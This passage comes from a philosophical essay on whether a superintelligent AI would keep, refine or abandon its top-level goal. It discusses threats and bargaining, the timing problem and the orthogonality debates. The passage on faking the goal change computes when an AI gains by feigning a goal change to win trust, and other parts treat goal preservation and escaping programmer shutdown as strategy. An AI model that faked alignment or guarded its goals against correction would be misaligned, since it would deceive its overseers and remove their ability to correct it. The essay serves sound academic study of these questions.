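Unlike the drug, which wears off, a system's edit to its own goal may be irreversible. The general argument for goal preservation implies that the edited system will protect its new goal as firmly as it protected the old one. Before the edit, the system could plant a hidden program to restore the old goal later. But Miller and colleagues point out that the edited system would search for such a program, and that other agents would trust the change less if they suspected that one existed. A temporary change works against a robber because the danger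 is over in fifteen minutes, but an ally who has to rely on the system for a century would want a more permanent one.

Parfit also considers whether merely seeming changed is enough. Someone who appears trustworthy but secretly breaks promises whenever doing so benefits them may do better than someone who really is trustworthy. This stops working if people are transparent, meaning they can't deceive each other, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate. A machine that lets others inspect its code might come closer to transparency than any person.

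But a disposition that is worth acquiring can still lead to disaster. In another of Parfit's cases, two transparent people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because a threat against such a person would only hurt the one who made it. Then the man with the bomb forgetfully threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die.

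In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, since the likely benefit was great and the risk small, but irrational to refuse the coconut. He rejects the view that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that was best to have. A system deciding whether to edit itself doesn't need to settle this dispute. Whether or not the refusal is rational, the edited system would refuse, and the present system has to weigh the harm this would do before making the edit.

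### When the change pays

Suppose a system would achieve 100 by its present goal if others leave it alone, and nothing if they attack. It puts the chance of an attack at 0.5. If it visibly gives weight to others' aims, this chance falls to 0.05. But it will then spend part of its effort on those aims, so success will be worth only 70 by the old goal. The old goal scores both options:

- Keep the goal: 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 0 = 50
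- Change the goal: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 0 = 66.5

The system changes its goal. If the chance of attack under the original goal is p, keeping that goal is worth 100 × (1 − p), so changing it is better when p exceeds 0.335. If p is 0.5, the system would change its goal even if success afterwards were worth only 53.

The change has to be visible to others. If nobody notices it, the system still faces an even chance of attack and now has less to gain. Its expected value is then 0.50 × 70 = 35, which is worse than doing nothing. The change is worthwhile only if the chance of convincing others is at least 48 per cent.

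Faking the change is tempting because a successful fake keeps the full 100, and so is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. If others are certain to attack once they discover a fake, faking beats a real change whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. The paperclip maker faced this calculation, so good inspection matters a great deal. All these results also depend on the system's guesses about how other agents would react, which could be wrong.

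Other agents may be making similar changes. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has visibly changed its goals so that it can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have made this change, they get nothing.

### A friendly system far stronger than everyone else

But a system that nobody can seriously threaten does better by keeping its goal. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.02, keeping the goal is worth 98, while changing it is worth at most 70, even if the change removes all danger. Miller and colleagues therefore expect that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its utility function. The friendly superintelligence in this debate is usually assumed to have no rival, so the cases that depend on other agents would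 rarely apply to it.

The system might not start out that strong, and at first its programmers could still turn it off, like those in the paperclip story. But a system that already wants people to flourish has less to change about its goal. If its programmers are afraid only because they can't tell what it wants, it needs to show them its goal, which it can do without changing it. The paperclip maker also did this when it rewrote its code to be easier for people to understand. Changing the goal would help only with people who understood it and still wanted to attack, as a dictator might if the system wanted his prisoners to flourish.

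A superintelligence might also meet its equals later, on Earth or far beyond it. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic complications that nobody fully understands. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI expecting to meet such rivals might treat life on Earth well to show what kind of agent it is. If it allied with another agent by adopting some of that agent's aims, its partner might adopt some concern for people in return, which would make up for part of the loss.

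Threats are a particular problem for a friendly system. A kidnapper who threatens a city can influence a system that cares about the people there, just as the robber could influence the father. The same threat wouldn't influence a paperclip maker unless the city affected paperclip production. Even a very powerful friendly system may not be able to protect everyone at once. It would then have some reason to become an agent that visibly never gives in to threats. But it would risk what happened in the coconut case, where someone makes the threat anyway and carries it out, and this time a whole city could be lost.

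### Cheaper ways to be trusted

An agent can often get the same benefit without changing its top-level goal. Suppose the system in the example lets its rivals inspect its factories, which lowers the chance of attack to 0.10 but also lowers the value of the outcome without an attack by 5, to 95. The expected value is then 0.90 × 95 = 85.5, compared with 66.5 for changing its goal. Inspection is better as long as it brings the chance of attack below 0.30.

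A contract can serve a similar purpose if someone can enforce it, and so can putting a decision out of one's own reach. If the father's safe had had a time lock, the robber would have gained nothing by threatening him, but might still have wanted to silence the witnesses. People dealing with an AI can make commitments too. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks people depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with an attack that may fail. People could therefore make an attack less likely by credibly committing to make cooperation more attractive.

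In a footnote, Bostrom mentions an even easier method for agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal for the sake of that evidence, but it could get the same result by acting at every moment as if it had the goal. This would also be enough to win trust if others judge the agent only by what it does, but not if they can read its goals and see that it will have a reason to change its behaviour next year. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a post on an online forum, calls it "almost a theorem" that an agent maximising expected utility is stable under self-modification, but one of its caveats is that other agents care only about the agent's decisions and not about its internal structure.

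Reputation has a similar weakness. An agent that deals repeatedly with the same partners has a reason to keep its word. But Miller and colleagues note that a machine able to rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can later win back trust by visibly changing its utility function. Others know this, so they trust its reputation less. Contracts are also of little use between two systems that are both stronger than any court. A real change of goal would be most valuable between such equals, which can inspect each other but have no outside means of binding each other.

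Even there, the change could be narrow. A system that adopted Bostrom's goal of honouring its commitments would still want people to flourish, and would give up only the freedom to break its word when doing so would help them. But narrow changes also have drawbacks. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if he can't tell. An AGI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AGI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an honest AGI expects to lose 50, while one that everybody knows to be a liar loses only 20.

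A rule against giving in to blackmail would be hard even to write. Miller and colleagues ask how the rule would distinguish an opponent who demands $80 out of $100 from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. If a friendly system drew the line too narrowly, kidnappers would find a threat the rule didn't cover. If it drew the line too broadly, it might refuse a reasonable demand and let people die as a result.

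## The claim that dropping a goal is not irrational

The cases of threats and bargains assume that preserving a goal is rational unless something special makes a change worthwhile. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can drop a goal with nothing to gain from doing so and still not be irrational in the sense that Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments require. They are disputing one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any final goal would lead a superintelligence to pursue the same few instrumental goals. Bostrom lists goal preservation as one of these.

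### Means and ends

An agent is means-rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses those ends based on reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows which button would do it. If he intends to press the button, his means fit his end. But if people's reasons depend on what is valuable independently of their desires, he has no reason to want the war.

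Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because his orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to have almost any final goal. He therefore can't assume that it has good reasons for its goal. A system that did choose its goals for reasons could also find reasons to give one up.

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality demands. Suppose a woman intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that she must register online to do so, but doesn't intend to register. Something has gone wrong, and there are two ways to state the rule she is breaking:

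- **Narrow scope:** if she intends to swim and believes that she must register, rationality requires her to intend to register.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires her not to combine intending to swim, believing that she must register, and not intending to register.

On the narrow reading, she has to register as long as she has the intention and the belief. On the wide reading, she can also comply by giving up the race. Once she does, she breaks neither rule, because the narrow one no longer applies to her and she satisfies the wide one.

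### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent can drop a goal without neglecting anything it must do for a goal that it has. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and drops it, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She hadn't failed to eat any cake on Monday night, because nobody was offering her any, and by the time she declined it on Tuesday she no longer had the goal.

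In an online discussion of the paper, one reader restated Ronya's goal as minimizing the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. The reader argued that she should keep the goal, because on Monday night she can predict that this number will be 0 if she keeps it and 1 if she drops it. Southan replied that if she drops the goal and then refuses cake, she fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal". A refusal counts against her only while she has the goal, so her failures come to 0 either way.

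The paper claims only that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep a goal. It accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational. It does not predict that a superintelligence would drop its goals.

An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. Someone may refuse Yudkowsky's murder pill because he believes murder is wrong. Or suppose the last person on earth wants her values to be consistent, but then drops this goal and adopts inconsistent values. If consistency was good for her, her life will go worse, and she has made a mistake about her own welfare. But Bostrom meant the thesis to cover any likely superintelligence, including one with no moral beliefs or welfare of its own, so his argument can't rely on such reasons.

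If Southan and colleagues are right, Bostrom was wrong to call it generally irrational to change one's top goal, and a forecaster could no longer infer from a friendly superintelligence's rationality alone that it would go on caring about people. It might still do so, since the fact that dropping a goal isn't irrational doesn't give it a motive to drop this one.

### The blue wall

A critic of the paper answered with a case adapted from one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a certain wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button.

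The critic agreed that Marian does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. Her mistake comes on the first day, at the moment when she decides not to press. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that she won't get one without pressing the button. (If her sister were going to finish the job anyway, Marian could safely lose interest.)

Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, which they call the "delay objection". They grant that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later. If Marian poured away her paint on the first day, she would still want a blue wall on the second and be unable to produce one. But they make an exception where the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian drops the goal, she fails to produce a blue wall only after she has stopped wanting one, so she never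 fails at a goal that she has at the time.

The critic replied that someone is means-irrational when she doesn't take the means she believes necessary to her goal, whether or not she achieves the goal. A swimmer who registers for her race but misses it because her train breaks down isn't irrational, while one who believes she must register and doesn't bother is, even if a friend has secretly registered her. On the first day, Marian doesn't take the means she believes necessary.

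Southan and colleagues' defence of their exception also covers cases in which the exception gives the wrong answer. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to have his house. He burns the only copy of his will, knowing that the house will now go to his brother, and dies that night. By the time the brother gets the house, the man has no goals, so he never fails at a goal while he has it. But burning the will was plainly irrational, given what he wanted when he burned it. Southan and colleagues could limit the exception to goals that an agent drops while alive, but they would then need a different justification, because theirs applies equally well to the dying man.

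Marian violates the wide-scope rule too, because on the first day she intends to paint the wall and believes that she must press the button, but doesn't intend to press it. She could decide not to press it without violating the rule only if she dropped the goal at the same time, as a swimmer might decide that a race isn't worth the bother of registering. The paper's conclusion seems right for changes of mind like that.

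The objection also doesn't need a rule that connects what Marian wants on one day with what she does on the next. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) notes that it isn't obvious whether rationality imposes any genuine constraints across time, since the standard examples all concern attitudes that a person holds at the same time. Marian's attitudes on the first day are a standard example of this kind.

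A superintelligence deciding whether to edit its goal file would be in Marian's position. It would have its old goal until the edit took effect, including while it predicted the results. If it wanted people to flourish and foresaw that they would do worse after the edit, going ahead would be means-irrational.

### Two ways to score the future

Some of the people who discussed the paper thought that the two sides were describing different agents. Let V_t be an agent's values at time t, let s_t be the state of the world at that time, and let t0 be the moment of decision. E stands for the expected value, and Σ adds up the scores for all future times. An agent could maximise either of these:

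- **Today's values:** E[Σ V_t0(s_t)]
- **The values of the time:** E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues follows the first formula, and their hedonistic agent follows the second.

Suppose Marian looks ten days ahead. If she presses the button, she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall, and a blue wall is worth 1 a day to someone who wants it. If she doesn't press, the wall will stay unfinished and she will want only to sit in her garden. She is certain to be able to do that, and it will be worth 1 a day by her new values, though it is worth nothing by today's.

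| Scored by | Presses the button | Doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Today's values | 9 | 0 |
| The values of the time | 9 | 10 |

With the first formula she presses. With the second she doesn't, just as the hedonistic agent swaps its chess goal for an easier one.

Southan did not accept either formula as a statement of the argument. He said the paper claims only that dropping a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. One could try to capture this by counting an agent's failures only at goals it still has when it fails. Marian then expects 0.1 failures if she presses the button and none if she doesn't. But an agent that minimised this count would drop every goal it had any chance of failing at, which is no more sensible than the second formula. Treating means-rationality as a rule that forbids certain choices, instead of a score to maximise, avoids this result. The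 rule then permits Marian either to press or not to press, so it doesn't help predict which she will do.

Other readers suspected that the argument worked only for an agent that looks one step ahead. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also gives the agent the goal of making cakes. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips is indifferent. If it plans even two steps ahead, it will usually want to keep its goal, because otherwise it would spend the second step making cakes. Southan said the argument didn't depend on short-sightedness, and nothing in the cake case limits Ronya's foresight.

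Short-sightedness is still a separate danger. One reader imagined an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing people wouldn't produce more paperclips within the period it plans for, the agent loses nothing by deleting the part of its goal about not killing. Similarly, a friendly system that planned only a year ahead could delete a safeguard that nobody would need within that year.

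After the translation, the word "irrational" matters less than which formula describes a superintelligence, and so whether it would care now about what happens after it has stopped caring. One critic thought that caring in this way was part of having a goal at all. An employee who says his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't really have that goal. Southan preferred to define a top-level goal more broadly, as any end that an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. He imagined an altruist, an egoist and an AI that wants to destroy buildings, and asked why any of them should protect their goals merely because they have them.

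Another participant, who expected advanced AI systems to protect their goals, gave reasons that don't depend on the definition. The participant argued that people mostly judge the future by what they care about now, that nobody has a good plan for building a very useful AI that doesn't, and that attempts to describe an agent indifferent to changes in its goals had so far produced nothing satisfactory. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it concerns machines that resemble people or today's AI, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about any superintelligence, however alien.

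That narrower conclusion may be enough for a friendly superintelligence. Its designers would want it to care now about how people fare next year, whatever its goals are by then. If they succeed, it will follow the first formula. An agent that follows the second might sincerely want people to flourish and still have no objection to adopting an easier goal later the same day.

### The angel and the inheritance

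An agent that judges the future by its present values still has to decide how to deal with a later self that has different ones. Suppose a woman inherits some money. She scores giving all of it to a hospital at 10 and spending it on a yacht at 0. An angel tells her that he will change her preferences while she sleeps, so that in the morning she will want the yacht and not care about the hospital. Tonight she can put the money in a trust that can't be undone. The trust will take 40 per cent in fees and give the rest to the hospital, which she scores at 6. Otherwise she will decide what to do with the money in the morning.

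Theories of choice over time give her different advice:

| Theory | Tonight | In the morning | Score by tonight's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Waits, planning to give everything | Buys the yacht | 0 |
| Sophisticated choice | Signs the trust | Has nothing left to decide | 6 |
| Resolute choice | Waits, planning to give everything | Gives everything, as planned | 10 |

The naive chooser picks the plan that looks best tonight and overlooks that she won't want to carry it out in the morning. The sophisticated chooser treats her morning self as someone else whose behaviour she has to predict. The resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it even after her preferences change.

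Now suppose that she can pay the angel to go away. The naive chooser doesn't pay, because she expects to give the hospital everything anyway. The resolute chooser doesn't pay either, because she trusts that she will still follow her plan the next day. The sophisticated chooser will pay up to 4, the difference in value between the full gift and the trust. Only she acts as Bostrom predicts, spending resources to keep her preferences as they are.

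Southan and colleagues would say that if the woman buys the yacht in the morning, she doesn't fail at any goal she has by then. The sophisticated chooser agrees, which is why she signs the trust.

Resolute choice would make goal preservation unnecessary, but it is hard to defend by means-rationality alone. By morning the woman has come to prefer the yacht. If what is rational for her depends on her preferences when she acts, she needs some further reason to stick to last night's plan. A machine that kept carrying out its old plan in every situation, whatever its goal file now contained, would in practice still have the old goal.

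### What holds for most goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent is likely to choose, rather than what rationality requires. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that if an agent's basic desires are picked at random, rationality makes some choices more likely than others. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom conjectured, towards preserving its desires.

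A toy example shows how random desires could produce the second bias. An agent will later choose one of three outcomes, which it now scores at 9, 4 and 2. If it keeps its desires, it will choose the outcome worth 9. If someone replaces them with new desires picked at random, it is equally likely to choose any of the three, and the average by its present scores is 5. Keeping its desires would be better by its present scores for any three scores that are not all equal. But if the agent knows that its new desires would also favour the outcome worth 9, it loses nothing by the change. A bias of this kind makes an agent more likely to preserve its desires, but does not guarantee that it will do so in a particular case.

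A reader of an earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, complained that the models were too simple because they gave the agent no way to put itself in a better position for later. The complaint concerned Gallow's conclusions about goals such as acquiring resources, and it is a weaker objection to the result on desires. That result also does not solve the timing problem. Standard decision theory scores an option by the desires the agent has when it chooses, so it assumes the first formula from the start.

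Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also challenges the thesis, but on different grounds. Anyone who holds that keeping a goal helps to "promote" it must explain what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers probability-based accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, and fit-based accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. He argues that neither supports Bostrom's argument and that accepting either one weakens the case for alarm. He concludes that "we needn't be scared", at least by arguments from instrumental convergence.

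Whether keeping a goal makes its achievement more likely depends on what we compare it with. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of flourishing if the system that runs hospitals keeps that goal, and a 40 per cent chance if it adopts the goal of long life instead. Keeping the goal makes flourishing more likely than changing it would. But if the system was always certain to keep its goal, the chance was already 70 per cent before it decided, so its decision didn't raise it. The fit between the world and a goal raises a different problem. Each stroke of Marian's brush brings the world closer to her goal by making the wall bluer, but pressing the button doesn't do this.

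An agent that maximises expected utility compares 70 per cent with 40 per cent and picks the higher. It doesn't need to ask whether keeping its goal promotes that goal relative to some baseline. Sharadin's challenge therefore applies mainly to the sweeping claim that nearly every possible goal favours the same means. A friendly superintelligence with a definite goal needs only a forecast of how people would fare under each option, though the figures of 70 and 40 per cent would be very hard to estimate.

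## The case that it would revise its goals

The argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent's knowledge and its top-level goal are separate, so its knowledge can grow without changing the goal. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig challenges this assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), where he calls Bostrom's reasoning the "finality argument". Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it finds its own way to a destination someone else has chosen, but philosophers since Kant have usually meant that an autonomous agent chooses its own goals. Totschnig thinks that an AI with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in this sense, and might well change the goal its makers gave it. He claims only that such a machine is possible, and leaves open whether anyone could build one today.

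### Whether intelligence extends to ends

Totschnig argues that an AI that understood the world in general would also understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if the goal serves some value. A hospital system told to make people live as long as possible would therefore look for the value of long life, and would drop the goal if it found none. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, but Totschnig considers four possible sources (the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution and the agent's own will) and argues that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal whichever is correct.

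But people often act on desires that they can't ground in anything further. A mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her son still feeds him, without needing a better reason. A machine might likewise understand that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. And if it did drop the goal because nothing justified it, a defender of Bostrom could say that it must have wanted justified goals all along, and that this deeper goal never changed.

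In the 2008 comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader expected a greater mind to question its values at least as hard as people do, and put the burden of proof on those who think its values would stay fixed. They have to believe, the reader argued, that people question their values mainly because human minds are a sloppy product of evolution. Many of them do believe this. In their view, a woman who leaves politics to look after her family may have wanted both things all along, with no settled ranking between them, whereas a well-built machine would have a ranking. Totschnig grants that this explains some human changes of direction but doubts that it explains all of them, since people also change course because they have come to see the world differently.

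In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual argument that AI might destroy humanity relies on two senses of "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that seized power stations to improve its chess would have looked beyond the chessboard as the general looks beyond the battle, and they see no reason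 why it would then stop short of asking whether chess matters.

They illustrate this with an imaginary, hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the usual account, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They doubt that any notion of intelligence could include the first thought but exclude the second. The comparison with the general doesn't quite support their conclusion, though. She gives up the battle for the sake of the war, which is a change of means, and nothing in the example makes her doubt the war.

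The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "more important" means "more important by this agent's goals", then an agent that wants only to win at Go will correctly reject the thought that something is more important than winning.

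In an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a reader compared the superintelligence's position to knowing for certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if white wins a particular game of Go. You would fully understand what someone meant by saying that the game isn't everything, but you would think they were terribly mistaken and return to the game.

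This defence depends on "more important" having no meaning apart from an agent's goals. Häggström says morality could override a machine's goal only if moral truths existed independently of what anyone wants, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would move the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he admits that his own case is somewhat circular. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maker couldn't come to see preserving ecosystems as a better goal, he answered that a machine that switched for this reason never really had the paperclip goal. In that answer he assumed that stable final goals of this kind are possible. The claim that Totschnig's machine must have wanted justified goals all along has the same fault, since anyone can redescribe any change of goal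 that way afterwards.

Both sides therefore rely on claims they haven't established. Totschnig, like Müller and Cannon, makes it plausible that a general intelligence could examine its top-level goal, but their case also requires that examining the goal would change it. Their opponents make it plausible that a brilliant mind with a silly goal could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this possibility from the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, and complains that people conflate the two. Only the stronger claim would help a forecaster much in predicting what minds people are likely to build, and those minds may not have fixed goals at all.

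Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent's goal may change as the agent reflects, until it reaches a stable goal, meaning one that further reflection would not change. Nearly every goal is stable if intelligence and goals are independent, but only one is if the Tall Order is true. The number of stable goals could also be somewhere in between, and designers would then try to start the system close to a good one.

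Reflection could still turn out badly for people. Häggström notes that if the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that discovered this and acted on it would have reason to replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram. In that case, a system that began by wanting people to flourish would kill everyone as a result of improving its ethics. Reflection might also come too late. The reader who described the secret prison imagined a machine so busy with Go that it doesn't think about ethics until some 30 million years later, after it has destroyed all life and proved every theorem about the game.

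### Refining a goal and replacing it

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from a premise that Bostrom accepts, that nobody can fully specify a complicated goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long. It also doesn't settle whether a clip counts if it can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. If only usable clips count, the machine has a reason to leave some paper and some people. Since programmers can't foresee all such questions, the system has to learn what its final goal is, and Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

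He calls the difficulty here "Hume's dilemma". If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change was arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. His answer is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making a vague end more specific. The standard for doing this well is coherence, meaning that the agent's beliefs, plans and reading of the goal should fit together. For example, a machine that learns that a certain material doesn't exist can't coherently keep the goal of making paperclips from it.

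Petersen then argues that a machine working out what its goal means would look at what its designers wanted. It would find no sharp line between their aims and other people's, so it would try to reconcile everyone's aims, which he thinks is very close to ethical reasoning. But a machine could know what everybody wants without adopting those aims, as a salesman does. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument needs many claims to be true together. Six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals, because a machine whose programmers specified a paperclip by its exact alloy,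 shape and size might have nothing to learn about what its goal means.

Hume's dilemma is less troubling if one distinguishes a goal from an agent's current opinion about what the goal requires. Suppose Clara asks her friend Tom to buy her father a birthday present that he will like. Tom buys a bottle of whisky, then hears that her father has given up drinking and taken up gardening, so he exchanges the whisky for pruning shears. Tom has changed his plan but kept the goal. If he instead decided that Clara's father ought to lose weight, and bought him a gym membership knowing he would hate it, Tom would have replaced the goal.

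In expected-utility notation, Tom scores each present a by U(a, θ), where θ is the father's tastes, which Tom doesn't know for certain. U is 1 if the father likes the present and 0 if he doesn't. At first Tom gives whisky a 0.8 chance of pleasing him and secateurs 0.2. After the news, he changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. His probabilities for θ have changed, but U hasn't. When he buys the gym membership, U itself has changed, because he now gives a high score to a present he expects the father to dislike.

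When Tom bought the whisky, he would have wanted to know about the gardening. By the standard he had then, the whisky was a mistake and the gym membership is a worse one. As a rough test, a change refines a goal if the earlier agent, told what the later one knows, would approve of the change by the goal it had then. Bostrom's argument gives an agent as strong a reason to seek refinements as to refuse replacements, since a system that wants people to flourish will do badly if it is wrong about what flourishing involves.

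### When the terms of a goal stop applying

Totschnig's second argument is that the meaning of any goal depends on an understanding of the world that may turn out to be wrong. Exact technical language doesn't avoid the problem. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, whose definitions rest on physical theories. He asks what we would do today with an old instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could read it as its writers did and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or try to guess what they would have asked for if they had known modern chemistry. Judges argue about a similar choice when they read old constitutions.

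In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a friendly system with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suggests that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might turn out to be undefined in the same way, and concludes that an AI's effort to understand the world is in tension with keeping its goals.

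The argument for goal preservation does not help this system. If it is certain that there are no souls, its goal gives every possible future a score of zero, so it neither gains nor loses by adopting another goal. If it leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that souls exist, that chance is the only thing that affects its score, and it will keep filling churches for as long as it runs. Its designers would presumably have wanted neither outcome. They might have hoped that it would ask why they cared about souls and find a reason that still applied without souls, such as their wish for people to be kind to one another. But it would do this only if its goal already required it to consult their reasons.

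Tegmark's other examples are less convincing. He points out that adults don't share the interests they had as small children, and that there is no evidence that such changes stop above some level of intelligence. But a child's brain matures as well as learns, so an adult's boredom with *Teletubbies* may have little to do with reflection. He also compares a machine's goal to the goals people get from their genes, which they get around by using birth control. But people never wanted to spread their genes. They wanted sex, company and children, to varying degrees, and birth control helps them get what they want. The example is a good reason to fear that a machine might end up with different goals from those its designers intended, but it doesn't show an agent abandoning its own goal.

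Tegmark asks readers to imagine that ants built them to share the ants' goals and help build anthills. He then asks whether they would spend the rest of their lives on anthills or become interested in more sophisticated questions. Most readers will be drawn to the more sophisticated questions, but they bring human curiosity to the thought experiment. A robot that wanted only anthills would be curious about whatever helped it build them.

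De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to solve a small version of the souls problem. An ontology here is the model of the world that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. If the agent's utility function refers to things in an old model and the agent adopts a new one, the function may no longer be well defined, which he calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

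De Blanc proposes looking for a translation from the new model's states to the old model's, and scoring each new state by what it translates into. A good translation lets each model predict the other as accurately as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent will observe. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The right-hand end still scored 1 and every other place 0, which is what most people would expect.

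This case is easy because the agent's goal is to stand at the end of the corridor. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand in the third place from the left, which in the old corridor of four places was also the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different places. De Blanc's translation gives a score of 1 to the second from the right and about 0.5 to the third from the left, so the agent would go to the second from the right. Its old goal didn't favour either, because they were the same place in the old corridor, so the agent's new preference comes from the translation method.

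De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, since the inputs don't change when the model does. He rejects that solution because an agent may manipulate its inputs. A goal about people has to refer to things in a model that may become outdated.

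### Goals that point outside the program

Some designers have wanted their systems to revise the goal as written. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should treat friendliness as something outside its program that it tries to learn about. The programmers' statements, including those in its code, would be evidence about friendliness rather than its definition. Suppose Clara gives Tom a note that reads "whisky" and later tries to cross the word out. If Tom's goal is to buy whatever was originally written on the note, she is interfering with it, and he has a reason to hide the note. If his goal is to please her father and the note is a clue to what her father would like, she is helping him.

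For this to work, the goal has to point to the right thing. If it points to whatever the programmers say, the system could satisfy it by getting them to say something easy. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan for a program that overwrites itself, points instead to what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. In a 2008 comment, a reader familiar with the plan explained that the first program would not try to change the outside world before it overwrote itself, and that if anything went wrong, the new code would by default silently shut the system down and wipe it clean. Yudkowsky added that the first program might have to gather more information about people without disturbing anything, and that "look but don't touch" is a hard rule to write. A program has to know a good deal about what people value before it can know what not to disturb.

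Replacing all of a machine's code is one of the largest changes that could be made to it. The new program might have a goal that none of the original programmers could have stated. The change is still a refinement by the test of what the first program would approve, because that program was meant to produce whatever successor people would want on reflection.

The result then depends on what counts as reflection. Another reader complained that "reflective equilibrium" means only that the simulated mind can't think of any more changes it wants to make, which leaves open which changes it would want. People might reach a different equilibrium depending on which arguments they heard first, and different people might never agree. The first program would need a rule for handling these differences, which its programmers would have to choose. If the successor had a definite goal, it would also have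 Bostrom's reasons for guarding it, so a mistake in the rule could become permanent.

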